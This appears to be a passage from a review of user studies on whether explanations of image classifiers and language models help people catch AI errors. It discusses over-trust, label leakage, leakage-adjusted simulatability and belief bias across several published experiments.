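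Before each question, every group also saw a short definition of the label and three sample images of it. The extra help for the nearest-neighbours group was therefore that its images were chosen to resemble the photograph.

Each person answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 test questions. Ten of these had obvious answers, to screen out people who weren't paying attention, and only the other 30 counted. The researchers drew those 30 from 450 photographs per collection: 150 that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly, and 150 adversarial images, with small, deliberate pixel changes that cause the classifier to make a mistake.

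| Group | Verification accuracy, ImageNet | Verification accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people scored 0.14 points higher with GradCAM heatmaps than with the confidence score alone. They scored highest with nearest neighbours, significantly higher than with GradCAM or the salient-object map. The researchers do not list the 3.6-point lead of nearest neighbours over confidence alone among their significant differences.

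On dogs, people who saw nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label could have expected to score about 67%, which is higher than any group's average on dogs.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels on the unaltered photographs, and the two rates can be calculated from these figures by subtraction.

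| Group | Over-trust, ImageNet | Under-reliance, ImageNet | Over-trust, dogs | Under-reliance, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 39% | 14% | 58% | 25% |
| GradCAM | 41% | 11% | 61% | 22% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 40% | 13% | 68% | 21% |
| Salient object | 40% | 16% | 54% | 29% |
| Nearest neighbours | 37% | 11% | 67% | 20% |

With everyday objects, nearest-neighbour explanations lowered both under-reliance and over-trust, so people got somewhat better at telling right labels from wrong ones. With dogs, these explanations lowered under-reliance by about 4 points but raised over-trust by about 9. They mainly made people more likely to accept a label, with 73% of labels accepted, compared with 67% in the confidence-only group.

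The researchers based their explanation on individual photographs. When the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, the three neighbours are lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks, so the mistake is easy to see. When it confuses two similar breeds of dog, the neighbours look almost exactly like the dog in the photograph and seem to confirm the label. Heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog's body without highlighting any feature that distinguishes the two breeds. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

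Balanced sets show whether people can tell right labels from wrong ones, but not how often they would be right in ordinary use. To estimate that, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen reweighted their results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the full collections. The classifier labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. The nearest-neighbours group had accepted the label on 97% of these, and the confidence-only group on 87%. After reweighting, nearest neighbours went from one of the worst methods on dogs to the best, with an estimated accuracy of 82.88%. The estimate excluded the adversarial images, on which explanations had tended to make people accept wrong labels, and readiness to accept labels now improved accuracy.

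That estimate, 82.88%, is slightly higher than the 81.14% achieved by an automatic rule that accepts a label if the classifier's confidence is at least 50%. But the human estimate leaves out photographs with confidence scores of 30–40% and 60–80%, which the rule's figure includes. The researchers classed 74% of the remaining photographs as easy, meaning that the confidence score points to the right decision, so the rule gets all of these right. To match 82.88%, it would need to get only about 43% of the medium ones right. The rule would therefore probably have been more accurate than the people on the same photographs.

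The 11 experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, and they judged ImageNet photographs. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The order is the same as among the lay users, but the expert groups are too small to establish much. Knowing how heatmaps work also doesn't make someone an expert on what the photographs show.

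Verification scores also depend on the quality of the true labels. The researchers looked at ImageNet photographs of medium difficulty that the nearest-neighbours group had misjudged and found that about 63% had debatable true labels, so some of the "errors" were probably reasonable answers.

### Faster with highlights, but worse at catching errors

Separate rates matter just as much when the explanation is written. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a language model restates the question with its key facts marked in colour, then marks the same facts in matching colours where it uses them in its step-by-step answer. This should make the reasoning easier for readers to trace.

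In the user study, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. The researchers selected 60 right and 60 wrong answers, then made a plain version of each by removing the highlights, so the two groups read the same words. Participants had at most two minutes per question and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

| | With highlights | Plain text |
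|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Highlights cut the time by about a quarter. They also made people more likely to accept answers, whether correct or incorrect. The under-reliance rate fell from about 21% to 16%, and the over-trust rate rose from about 28% to 45%.

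Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how often the model is right. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues put the two accuracies into the weighted formula given above, using the models' actual accuracy on 17 sets of questions, and estimated that highlights would raise verification accuracy by 3.33 points on average. Part of that gain comes from the models themselves, which answered more accurately when they had to mark the facts. With the model's accuracy held equal for both versions, the formula gives these estimates:

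| Share of answers that are right | With highlights | Plain text | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 90% |

Users judge answers more accurately with highlights than with plain text once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The researchers' estimates are consistent with this. On a set of questions about spatial relations, where the models were right between about half and three-quarters of the time, highlights lowered estimated accuracy by about 2 points. When the model is right at least 80% of the time, highlights look better than plain text, but users would be more accurate than with either if they accepted every answer without reading it.

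The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, when participants ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect". This raises scores on wrong answers and lowers them on right ones, and it probably happened more often with plain text, which took longer to read. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the time limit. Second, the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. If about 30 people saw each version, the gain of nearly 6 points on right answers could easily be due to chance, though the 17-point loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

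The answers that people wrongly accepted suggest how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker had scored in the last quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two and answered "two", but it missed a third in the passage, from 37 yards. A reader who checked only the highlighted phrases would have found that they matched the answer.

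## Copying a visible label and trusting it too much

A participant who accepts a wrong label may have read the explanation and believed it, or may have ignored it and gone along with the system. The recorded answer is the same. Researchers who hide the label want to stop people from simply going along, and their argument rests on four premises:

1. A participant who sees the label can answer without using the explanation.
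2. Enough participants do so to distort the result.
3. With the label hidden, only the explanation can lead participants to the system's answer.
4. The resulting score tells us something that matters when people use the system.

All four have to hold. A study could remove the label and still leave people other ways to guess it, and a score unaffected by copying on an artificial task might have little to do with real decisions. If people rarely copy visible labels, there is little reason to hide them.

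People can answer without using the explanation, either by saying yes to everything or by working out the answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used science and mathematics problems from a hard Indian entrance exam. Among participants who saw the AI's answers with no explanation, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly, which is about chance.

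It is harder to establish how many people copy the label, because people can accept a label for other reasons. The over-trust rate sets an upper limit. Someone who copies every label accepts every wrong one, so if a group's over-trust rate is 40%, at most 40% of the group can be copying every label. The true share may be far lower, since people who guess, or who reason carefully but make a mistake, also accept wrong labels.

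Even a moderate amount of copying can distort a comparison. Suppose an explanation lowers over-trust by 20 points among people who use it, but 40% of participants copy every label with or without an explanation. The measured difference is then only 12 points, which a small study could easily miss. Copying can also make an explanation look more helpful than it is. If the mere presence of an explanation makes more people copy, accuracy will rise whenever most of the labels are right, even if nobody reads the explanation.

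### Skipping the explanation or believing it

If people skip explanations, a designer should make them easier to read. But if people read them and come away convinced of wrong answers, that change could do more damage.

Three comparisons help to tell the two apart.

| Comparison | If people skip the explanation | If its content persuades them |
|---|---|---|
| Label with explanation, against label alone | Over-trust is about equal | Over-trust is higher with the explanation |
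| Real explanation, against a meaningless one | Over-trust is about equal | Over-trust is higher with the real one |
| Time per item, with and without the explanation | Times are about equal | People take longer with the explanation |

The table leaves out the possibility that people don't read an explanation but still take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Over-trust would then be higher than with the label alone, just as it would be if the explanation's content had persuaded them. Researchers could show that the content played no part only by also testing a meaningless explanation.

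Time is the weakest of the three measures, because a page can be open without anyone reading it and people can be persuaded quickly. In the experiment by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, people shown highlighted reasoning worked faster but accepted more wrong answers. They may have read the highlights and skipped the rest.

### HIVE: judging predictions without their names

Kim and colleagues built two tasks into HIVE, their framework for testing explanations of image classifiers. Both tasks hid the name of the predicted class, because participants who saw it might have answered from what they already knew about birds or everyday objects.

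In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The explanations came from four methods. GradCAM and BagNet both produce heatmaps, but BagNet also uses its heatmap to make the prediction, adding up the evidence from small regions and picking the class with the highest total. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to stored patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree. Each combination of method, task and image collection had fifty participants, recruited online.

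| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

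Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every case, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. The last column is more worrying than the over-trust rates alone, because it shows how little acceptance depended on whether the prediction was right. With GradCAM on birds, participants accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones.

The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results are unlikely to be due to participants skipping the explanations. They had to rate how similar each matched pair of image patches looked, so they must at least have glanced at them. ProtoPNet had the largest difference between right and wrong predictions on birds and ProtoTree the smallest, so getting people to look at an explanation evidently isn't enough to make it useful. With ProtoTree, people often saw no similarity where the model found a match, and their ratings had almost no relation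 to the model's own scores (a correlation of 0.06).

In the distinction task, participants saw four unnamed candidates side by side, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. They could not simply defer to the system's choice, because the screen did not show it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

When the system identified the bird correctly, participants who saw GradCAM heatmaps picked the correct candidate 71.2% of the time, compared with 54.5% for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM, no better than guessing, and to 32.0% with BagNet.

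Kim and colleagues also asked the GradCAM and BagNet groups which candidate the system had chosen. This is a form of forward simulation, and it allows a rare comparison, on the same photographs, between identifying the system's choice and identifying the correct answer. When the system was wrong about the bird, people with GradCAM identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct candidate only 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps helped them see which candidate the system favoured, but not that it was mistaken. BagNet users identified the system's wrong choices only 30.0% of the time, even though the rule was simply to pick the heatmap with the most red. The four heatmaps must have looked much alike to most people.

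Neither task had a group without explanations. Kim and colleagues reasoned that participants would have nothing relevant to go on without the names or the explanations, so they compared the results with chance. This comparison works for the choice among four candidates, but less well for the agreement task. People with nothing to go on might assume that computer systems are usually right and so answer "right" in, for example, 60% of cases instead of half. In the dog-breed experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, even people without explanations accepted more than half of the wrong labels. HIVE therefore shows that people accept many wrong predictions when they have these explanations, but not that the explanations are the cause.

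Participants valued having explanations, even though the explanations had mostly given them little help. When asked how accurate a system without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it, they wanted on average 6.2 points more accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more for high-risk ones.

### Explanations next to a confidence score

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) focus on the comparison that HIVE lacks. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others saw an explanation as well.

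For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or the passage that most supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each answer option, including the wrong ones. The arguments were similar in tone and length.

Bansal and colleagues discouraged participants from copying the AI's answers. They chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT). For reviews, they paid participants five cents per correct decision and a 50-cent bonus for getting more than 90% right, which nobody could do by accepting every AI answer.

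On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, and people shown the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Copying every AI answer would have scored 84%, so many participants must have overruled the AI, usually correctly. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

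The flat totals combined changes in opposite directions. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on beer reviews and the LSAT when the AI was wrong. According to the abstract, explanations increased acceptance whether or not the AI was correct. Book reviews are an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the ones the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people working alone got those reviews right. After seeing a few obvious mistakes, participants may have started to ignore the AI.

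Skipping the explanations can't account for the harm on beer reviews and the LSAT, because people who ignored them would have done as well as the group that saw only the confidence score. On the reviews, the highlights probably led people to stop reading too early. When a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI highlights the praise, a hurried reader may never reach the complaint. This fits a pilot study on beer reviews, in which highlighting words supporting both answers did less harm when the AI was wrong. But the experiment included no meaningless explanations, so some of the effect may have come from highlighting itself, regardless of which words were highlighted.

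Bansal and colleagues also tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. For the reviews, they set the confidence threshold so that 25 of the 50 items fell below it, including seven of the AI's eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 items, so people who became more doubtful without getting better at spotting errors would lose more right answers than they gained.

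### Explanations for wrong answers and wrong scores

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer, which makes persuasion a more pressing worry. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measured this in high school graduates, who could follow an explanation of the exam problems but usually couldn't solve them. Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answer, from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full step-by-step reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

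| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-trust) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The table doesn't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but didn't change over-trust. The one-sided argument raised over-trust by about 4 points, and the two-sided one lowered it by about 7. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

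Part of the confusion comes from this paper's definition of "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, the group with no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, against 40.9% to 43.9% for the other groups. An explanation that leads users to accept many more additional right answers than wrong ones will lower this figure even if over-trust goes up.

The same experiment has better evidence on whether people read the explanations. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and when they didn't, they accepted 36%. People who skipped the reasoning would have no basis for reacting to it so differently. Part of this link may run the other way, since people who already believe an answer will probably judge its reasoning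 more kindly. People were also less accurate when they found the reasoning helpful, judging 56% of answers correctly, compared with 67% when they didn't.

Over-trust is harder to define when people can adjust a system's output instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 218 people rated the suitability of six job applicants from 0 to 100. Each CV came with a score from a simulated AI, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

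When a score was wrong, the researchers made its chart wrong in the same direction, so that a careful reader could catch the error by comparing the chart with the CV. One applicant was fluent in English and had above-average grades, yet the chart showed both as counting against them.

The charts had the opposite effect. People who saw them stayed significantly closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, though the charts made no clear difference for accurate scores. People with charts also felt that they understood the system better. Participants overall did notice a problem, since they moved an average of 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones.

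Hunsicker and colleagues take this to mean that the presence of an explanation may matter more than its content. But no group saw meaningless charts, so the data fit equally well with participants having read the charts and believed them. The effect was also small, and it came from an exploratory analysis after the planned test had failed to show that explanations help people notice errors. It is still useful evidence that people can fail to check an explanation against the case even when it contains visible signs of an error.

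### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can use a meaningless explanation to test whether people respond to what an explanation says or just to having one. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, did this with 80 people who were guessing whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants made their own guesses and then saw predictions from ABBA-cadabra, which was presented as an AI but was a program rigged to be right half the time. Half of the participants also got a written explanation for each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had been decisive.

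After committing to their own answer, participants switched to the AI's in about 8% of the cases where the two differed, whether or not they saw the bogus explanations. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 who had them. This difference is not significant, but switching was so rare in both groups that the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

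Spillner and colleagues saw no sign in the timings that people had ignored the explanations, but this does not amount to evidence that people read them.

The group with explanations was already slower on the first page, before any explanation appeared. The one explanation the paper prints in full is about 120 words long, and ten of that length would take most people around five minutes to read. Across both groups, participants spent an average of about three minutes on the second page, so some skimming seems likely.

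People who saw the explanations did report slightly more trust in the AI, although only 31 participants filled in that questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which justifications that conveyed no information affected trust about as much as real ones. How much people say they trust a system can evidently differ from how often they follow it.

Spillner and colleagues had no group with real explanations. The dog-breed experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had something close to all three conditions, because its salient-object map was uninformative about the classifier. Compared with the confidence score alone, over-trust was slightly lower with that map but 9 or 10 points higher with similar training images or one of the real heatmaps. If merely seeing a picture had made people more trusting, the uninformative map should have raised over-trust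 too. This is the best evidence among these experiments that the content of an explanation can lead people to accept a wrong label, but it comes from one set of photographs, and the differences were only a few points on everyday objects.

An experiment with language models as readers suggests instead that the presence of an explanation slightly raises confidence, even when the explanation belongs to a different forecast. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use and asked how far off it was likely to be. Some prompts also included a written account of that forecast, and others an account of a different week's forecast. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an account, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Accuracy hardly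 differed, at 45%, 48% and 46%.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the text's presence, not its content, raised confidence, but this is a stronger claim than their results support. The increase in confidence from mismatched accounts narrowly missed statistical significance, and the lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of account doesn't show that they work equally well.

Their last test produced a larger effect. The researchers corrupted the inputs, for instance by making past consumption implausibly low in winter, and asked whether the resulting forecast was reliable. The models wrongly trusted 70% of these forecasts without a written account and 85% with one. The accounts described the corrupted figures accurately and in sensible-sounding prose, which may have made the figures seem sensible too. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people, partly because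 a person can skip a paragraph, whereas a language model processes its whole prompt.

### When the explanation makes checking easy

Explanations can also reduce over-trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people who accept an AI's answer without checking it are choosing to save time and attention, so an explanation will change their behaviour only if it makes checking much easier.

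They tested this on mazes with one entrance and four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was correct 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-trust on small and medium mazes. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it lowered over-trust and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. The saving in effort that Fok and Weld described is greatest there, since on a small maze people can find the exit themselves about as easily as they can check the path.

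The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path out in words ("left, up, right, up" and so on). Over-trust was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from with the suggestion alone. The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, so participants apparently didn't think it was worth the effort to trace. It also didn't make them more trusting than the suggestion alone did, which counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence.

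Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall made errors more obvious, and the share of wrong suggestions people accepted fell to 0%. That figure comes from 15 people with three wrong suggestions each, so it is better evidence that over-trust can become rare than that it can disappear.

In a fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. Over-trust was also lower when the bonus was higher. A final experiment asked 76 people how much pay they would give up to have the explanation. They gave up more on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written ones.

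Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Judging the tone of a beer review is easy without help, and checking a written argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering the question. This plausibly explains the lack of benefit, but not why explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. If people had just ignored the explanations, their accuracy would have stayed the same.

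The results probably differ because of what the explanations contained. In the maze experiments, every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly went through a wall. Highlighted praise in a negative review contains no such mistake, because the praise really is there. Few explanations that people see in practice work like the maze path, so the result is more useful as a goal for designers than as a prediction of what current explanations will do.

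### Does verification hide copying or measure it?

A defender of verification can argue that researchers should study copying instead of treating it as contamination and hiding the label. People who use AI systems at work see the answer, and some will accept it without looking at the explanation. A test that hides the label can't measure how often this happens. If an explanation would help everyone who read it but hardly anybody reads it, then a difference of 12 points instead of 20 is the right estimate of its effect in use.

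I find no good reply to this as far as the effect in use is concerned.

Studies can directly measure the harm from copying by reporting the over-trust rate separately from under-reliance, alongside results from a group that sees only the label. Studies that hide the label can't collect this information.

The reply is weaker when the aim is to learn why people make mistakes. An over-trust rate of 55% could come from people who skipped the explanation, were convinced by it, or were guessing, and a designer needs to know which. Most of the experiments with visible labels lack at least one of the comparisons needed to separate these groups.

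The amount of copying also depends on how researchers design the study. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed it by raising the bonus, Bansal and colleagues discouraged it by paying extra for beating the AI, and Spillner and colleagues nearly eliminated switching by collecting people's own answers beforehand. A rate measured among online workers earning a few cents per item describes copying under those conditions. A radiologist with a full waiting list has different reasons for checking or not checking an answer, and could well copy more or less often than those workers did.

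## Label leakage and prior beliefs: why hiding the label is not enough

Researchers hide the label so that participants have to work out the system's answer from the explanation, but participants can still give that answer without doing so. If the explanation contains the answer, they can copy it. They can also ignore the explanation and judge the case themselves, which produces the same answer whenever they and the system are both right.

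### Explanations that contain the answer

An explanation leaks the label if it reveals the system's answer without conveying how the system reached it. For example, someone who reads in the LIME display that Hase and Bansal used that a film review has a 92% probability of being positive can predict "positive" without looking at any of the weights. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, participants see the explanation beside the test case, and Hase and Bansal point out that many explanation methods make this task trivial.

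Written explanations often leak the label too. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a question that asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the model's explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader could use the explanation to pick the model's answer from the list without seeing the question.

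Highlighting can reveal the label less visibly. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the classifier's answer is 0 and the second word if it is 1. Anyone who spots the pattern can predict every label without learning anything about the classifier. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a method that uses the predicted label to decide which features to highlight can make that label look more likely than it is, by leaving out features that count against it. The proof shows that such methods exist, but it doesn't show that the common ones behave this way.

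One way to decide whether copying the answer from an explanation counts as understanding is to give the person another case without an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues imagine a university that explains its admission decisions to applicants. Someone who reads "We received far too many applications" can tell that the application was rejected but can't predict what will happen to the next one, so by this standard copying doesn't count as understanding.

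People can still learn from an explanation that leaks the label. "Red breast and streaked sides, therefore purple finch" gives away the label, but it also names two features to look for in the next photograph. So Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in an explanation. They estimate that about 85% of the human-written explanations in one collection leaked the label, and 97% in another, so discarding them all would leave researchers little to test.

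### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues instead keep the leaking explanations and score them separately. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), needs three predictions of the system's label for each case: one from the case alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction. Then

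gain for one case = (1 if the prediction from both is correct, otherwise 0) − (1 if the prediction from the case alone is correct, otherwise 0)

LAS₁ = average gain over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = average gain over the non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) ÷ 2

Suppose that eight out of ten explanations leak, with these results:

| Explanations | Cases | Correct from the case alone | Correct with the explanation added | Average gain |
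|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 4 | 8 | +50 points |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 0 | −50 points |

Correct predictions rise from five to eight, so the ordinary simulation gain is 30 points. LAS is zero because it weights the two groups equally, and accuracy rose as much where the explanations gave the answer away as it fell where they didn't.

Adjusting for label leakage can change which explanations look best. Hase and colleagues had a language model predict answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It correctly predicted 92.3% of one system's answers when given that system's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. The system's explanations were slightly better by simulation accuracy, but their LAS was −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

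Equal weighting limits the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, the 50-point gain in the leaking group may come entirely from copying, yet it still counts for half of the score. The other half depends on only two cases, so one more correct prediction there would raise LAS by 25 points. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats Pruthi and colleagues' objection that a high rate of leakage can overwhelm the averaging.

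The test for leakage is also crude. With three possible answers, someone who guesses from an uninformative explanation will be right a third of the time, and the explanation will then count as leaking. An explanation also counts as leaking if it never states the answer but describes the evidence well enough for a reader to infer it. Three of the researchers repeated the procedure by hand on 600 cases and agreed with the language model about leakage on 78% of them. When they disagreed, the researchers had usually spotted a leak that the model missed.

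*REV* (2022) describes a variant that drops the adjustment and scores predictions against the true label, so it measures how much an explanation helps with the task rather than with predicting the system. Leakage also affects human ratings of explanations. When Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from online workers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, although the average difference was less than 0.2 on a five-point scale.

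### Predicting that the system will agree with you

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a claim by what one already believes instead of by the argument for it. In classic psychology experiments, people are more likely to reject a logically valid argument if it concludes that birds can't fly than if it concludes that cats can't. In a simulation test, participants show belief bias when they name what they see in the photograph, whatever the explanation suggests about the classifier.

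Yang, Vong and colleagues measured this tendency in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Participants saw a photograph and chose which of two labels a classifier had given it. The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted the classifier's label 85% of the time when the label was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. Another 66 people, who also saw heatmaps and similar training images, predicted it 79% of the time when it was right and 44% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw explanations were more willing to believe that the classifier had made a mistake, but they still failed to predict more than half of its mistakes.

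Whether these explanations appear helpful depends on how many of the classifier's mistakes the researchers include. In the experiment, two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and the explanations raised overall simulation accuracy from about 50% to 55%. If people predicted right labels and wrong labels as accurately as they did here, but the classifier was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower overall accuracy from about 80% to 75%. They would not change overall accuracy if the classifier were right about 64% of the time. Studies could avoid this ambiguity by reporting simulation accuracy separately for right and wrong labels.

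People's beliefs also affect what they take an explanation to mean. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare a heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each label. In symbols, for a label c, a heatmap e and a photograph x,

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × p(e | c, x)

P(c | x) is how likely people think the label is before they see the heatmap. The last term increases as the heatmap more closely resembles the one they would draw for that label. In one trial, people without a heatmap tended to expect the classifier to answer "toaster". The heatmap looked more like what people would mark for a quill, and people who saw it switched to "quill", the classifier's actual answer.

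The researchers estimated the first term from 41 people who made predictions without heatmaps, and the second from others who outlined the regions they considered important. Across 89 photographs, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with those of 46 people who saw heatmaps. Part of this match comes from the first term, since people with and without heatmaps saw the same photographs, but the full formula fitted better than the first term alone. On 33 of the photographs, the heatmap made people's predictions less accurate. If the theory is right, this will happen whenever a classifier reaches the answer people expect by using a part of the photograph they find strange.

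### A model that picks the last word of the question

A strong system makes belief bias hard to detect, because participants who answer from their own beliefs will usually give the same answer as the system. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, therefore compared a strong model with a deliberately odd one. Both answered questions by marking a few words in a Wikipedia passage. The strong model got about 75% of the questions right. The researchers trained the odd model to mark the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared, which was the right answer about 15% of the time.

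The researchers recruited 123 people online, who marked the words they expected the model to choose and then saw its choice. Some saw no explanation, and others saw the ten words that most influenced the model's answer. The researchers calculated influence using plain gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each word, and integrated gradients, which add up these responses along a path from a neutral input to the real one and should give a more reliable result.

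| Model | Highlights | Participant matched the model's answer | Participant matched the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | None | 16% | 48% |
| Odd | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Odd | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Strong | None | 45% | 46% |
| Strong | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Strong | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |

Without highlights, people never worked out the odd model's rule, even though they saw its answer after every question. They matched the model's answers 16% of the time, which is about what someone would score by giving the true answer to every question. But belief bias can't be the whole explanation, because they gave the true answer only 48% of the time, and many of their answers matched neither the true answer nor the model's. González and colleagues suggest that some people may have been choosing at random.

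Highlights helped people predict both models, but it is unclear what people learned from them. The highlights stayed visible during the test and could include the model's answer. With the strong model, they also raised the share of true answers from 46% to more than 80%, which suggests they showed people where in the passage to look. People could have matched the odd model's answers in the same way, without working out its rule.

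In the best-known result, the ranking of the two methods reversed between the two models. Integrated gradients scored higher on the strong model, 84% to 79%, and plain gradients scored higher on the odd one, 69% to 58%. A researcher who tested only the strong model would have recommended integrated gradients, which did worse when people's own answers were no help.

This reversal is fragile. González and colleagues left out each person's first 15 questions, after noticing that accuracy with highlights rose at around that point. With those questions included, accuracy was higher with plain gradients than with integrated gradients on both models, at 82% versus 71% on the strong one and 64% versus 34% on the odd one. Integrated gradients may take longer to learn from. The study also had only about ten people for each combination of model, highlights and type of passage, so a few unusually careful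 or careless participants could have changed the ranking.

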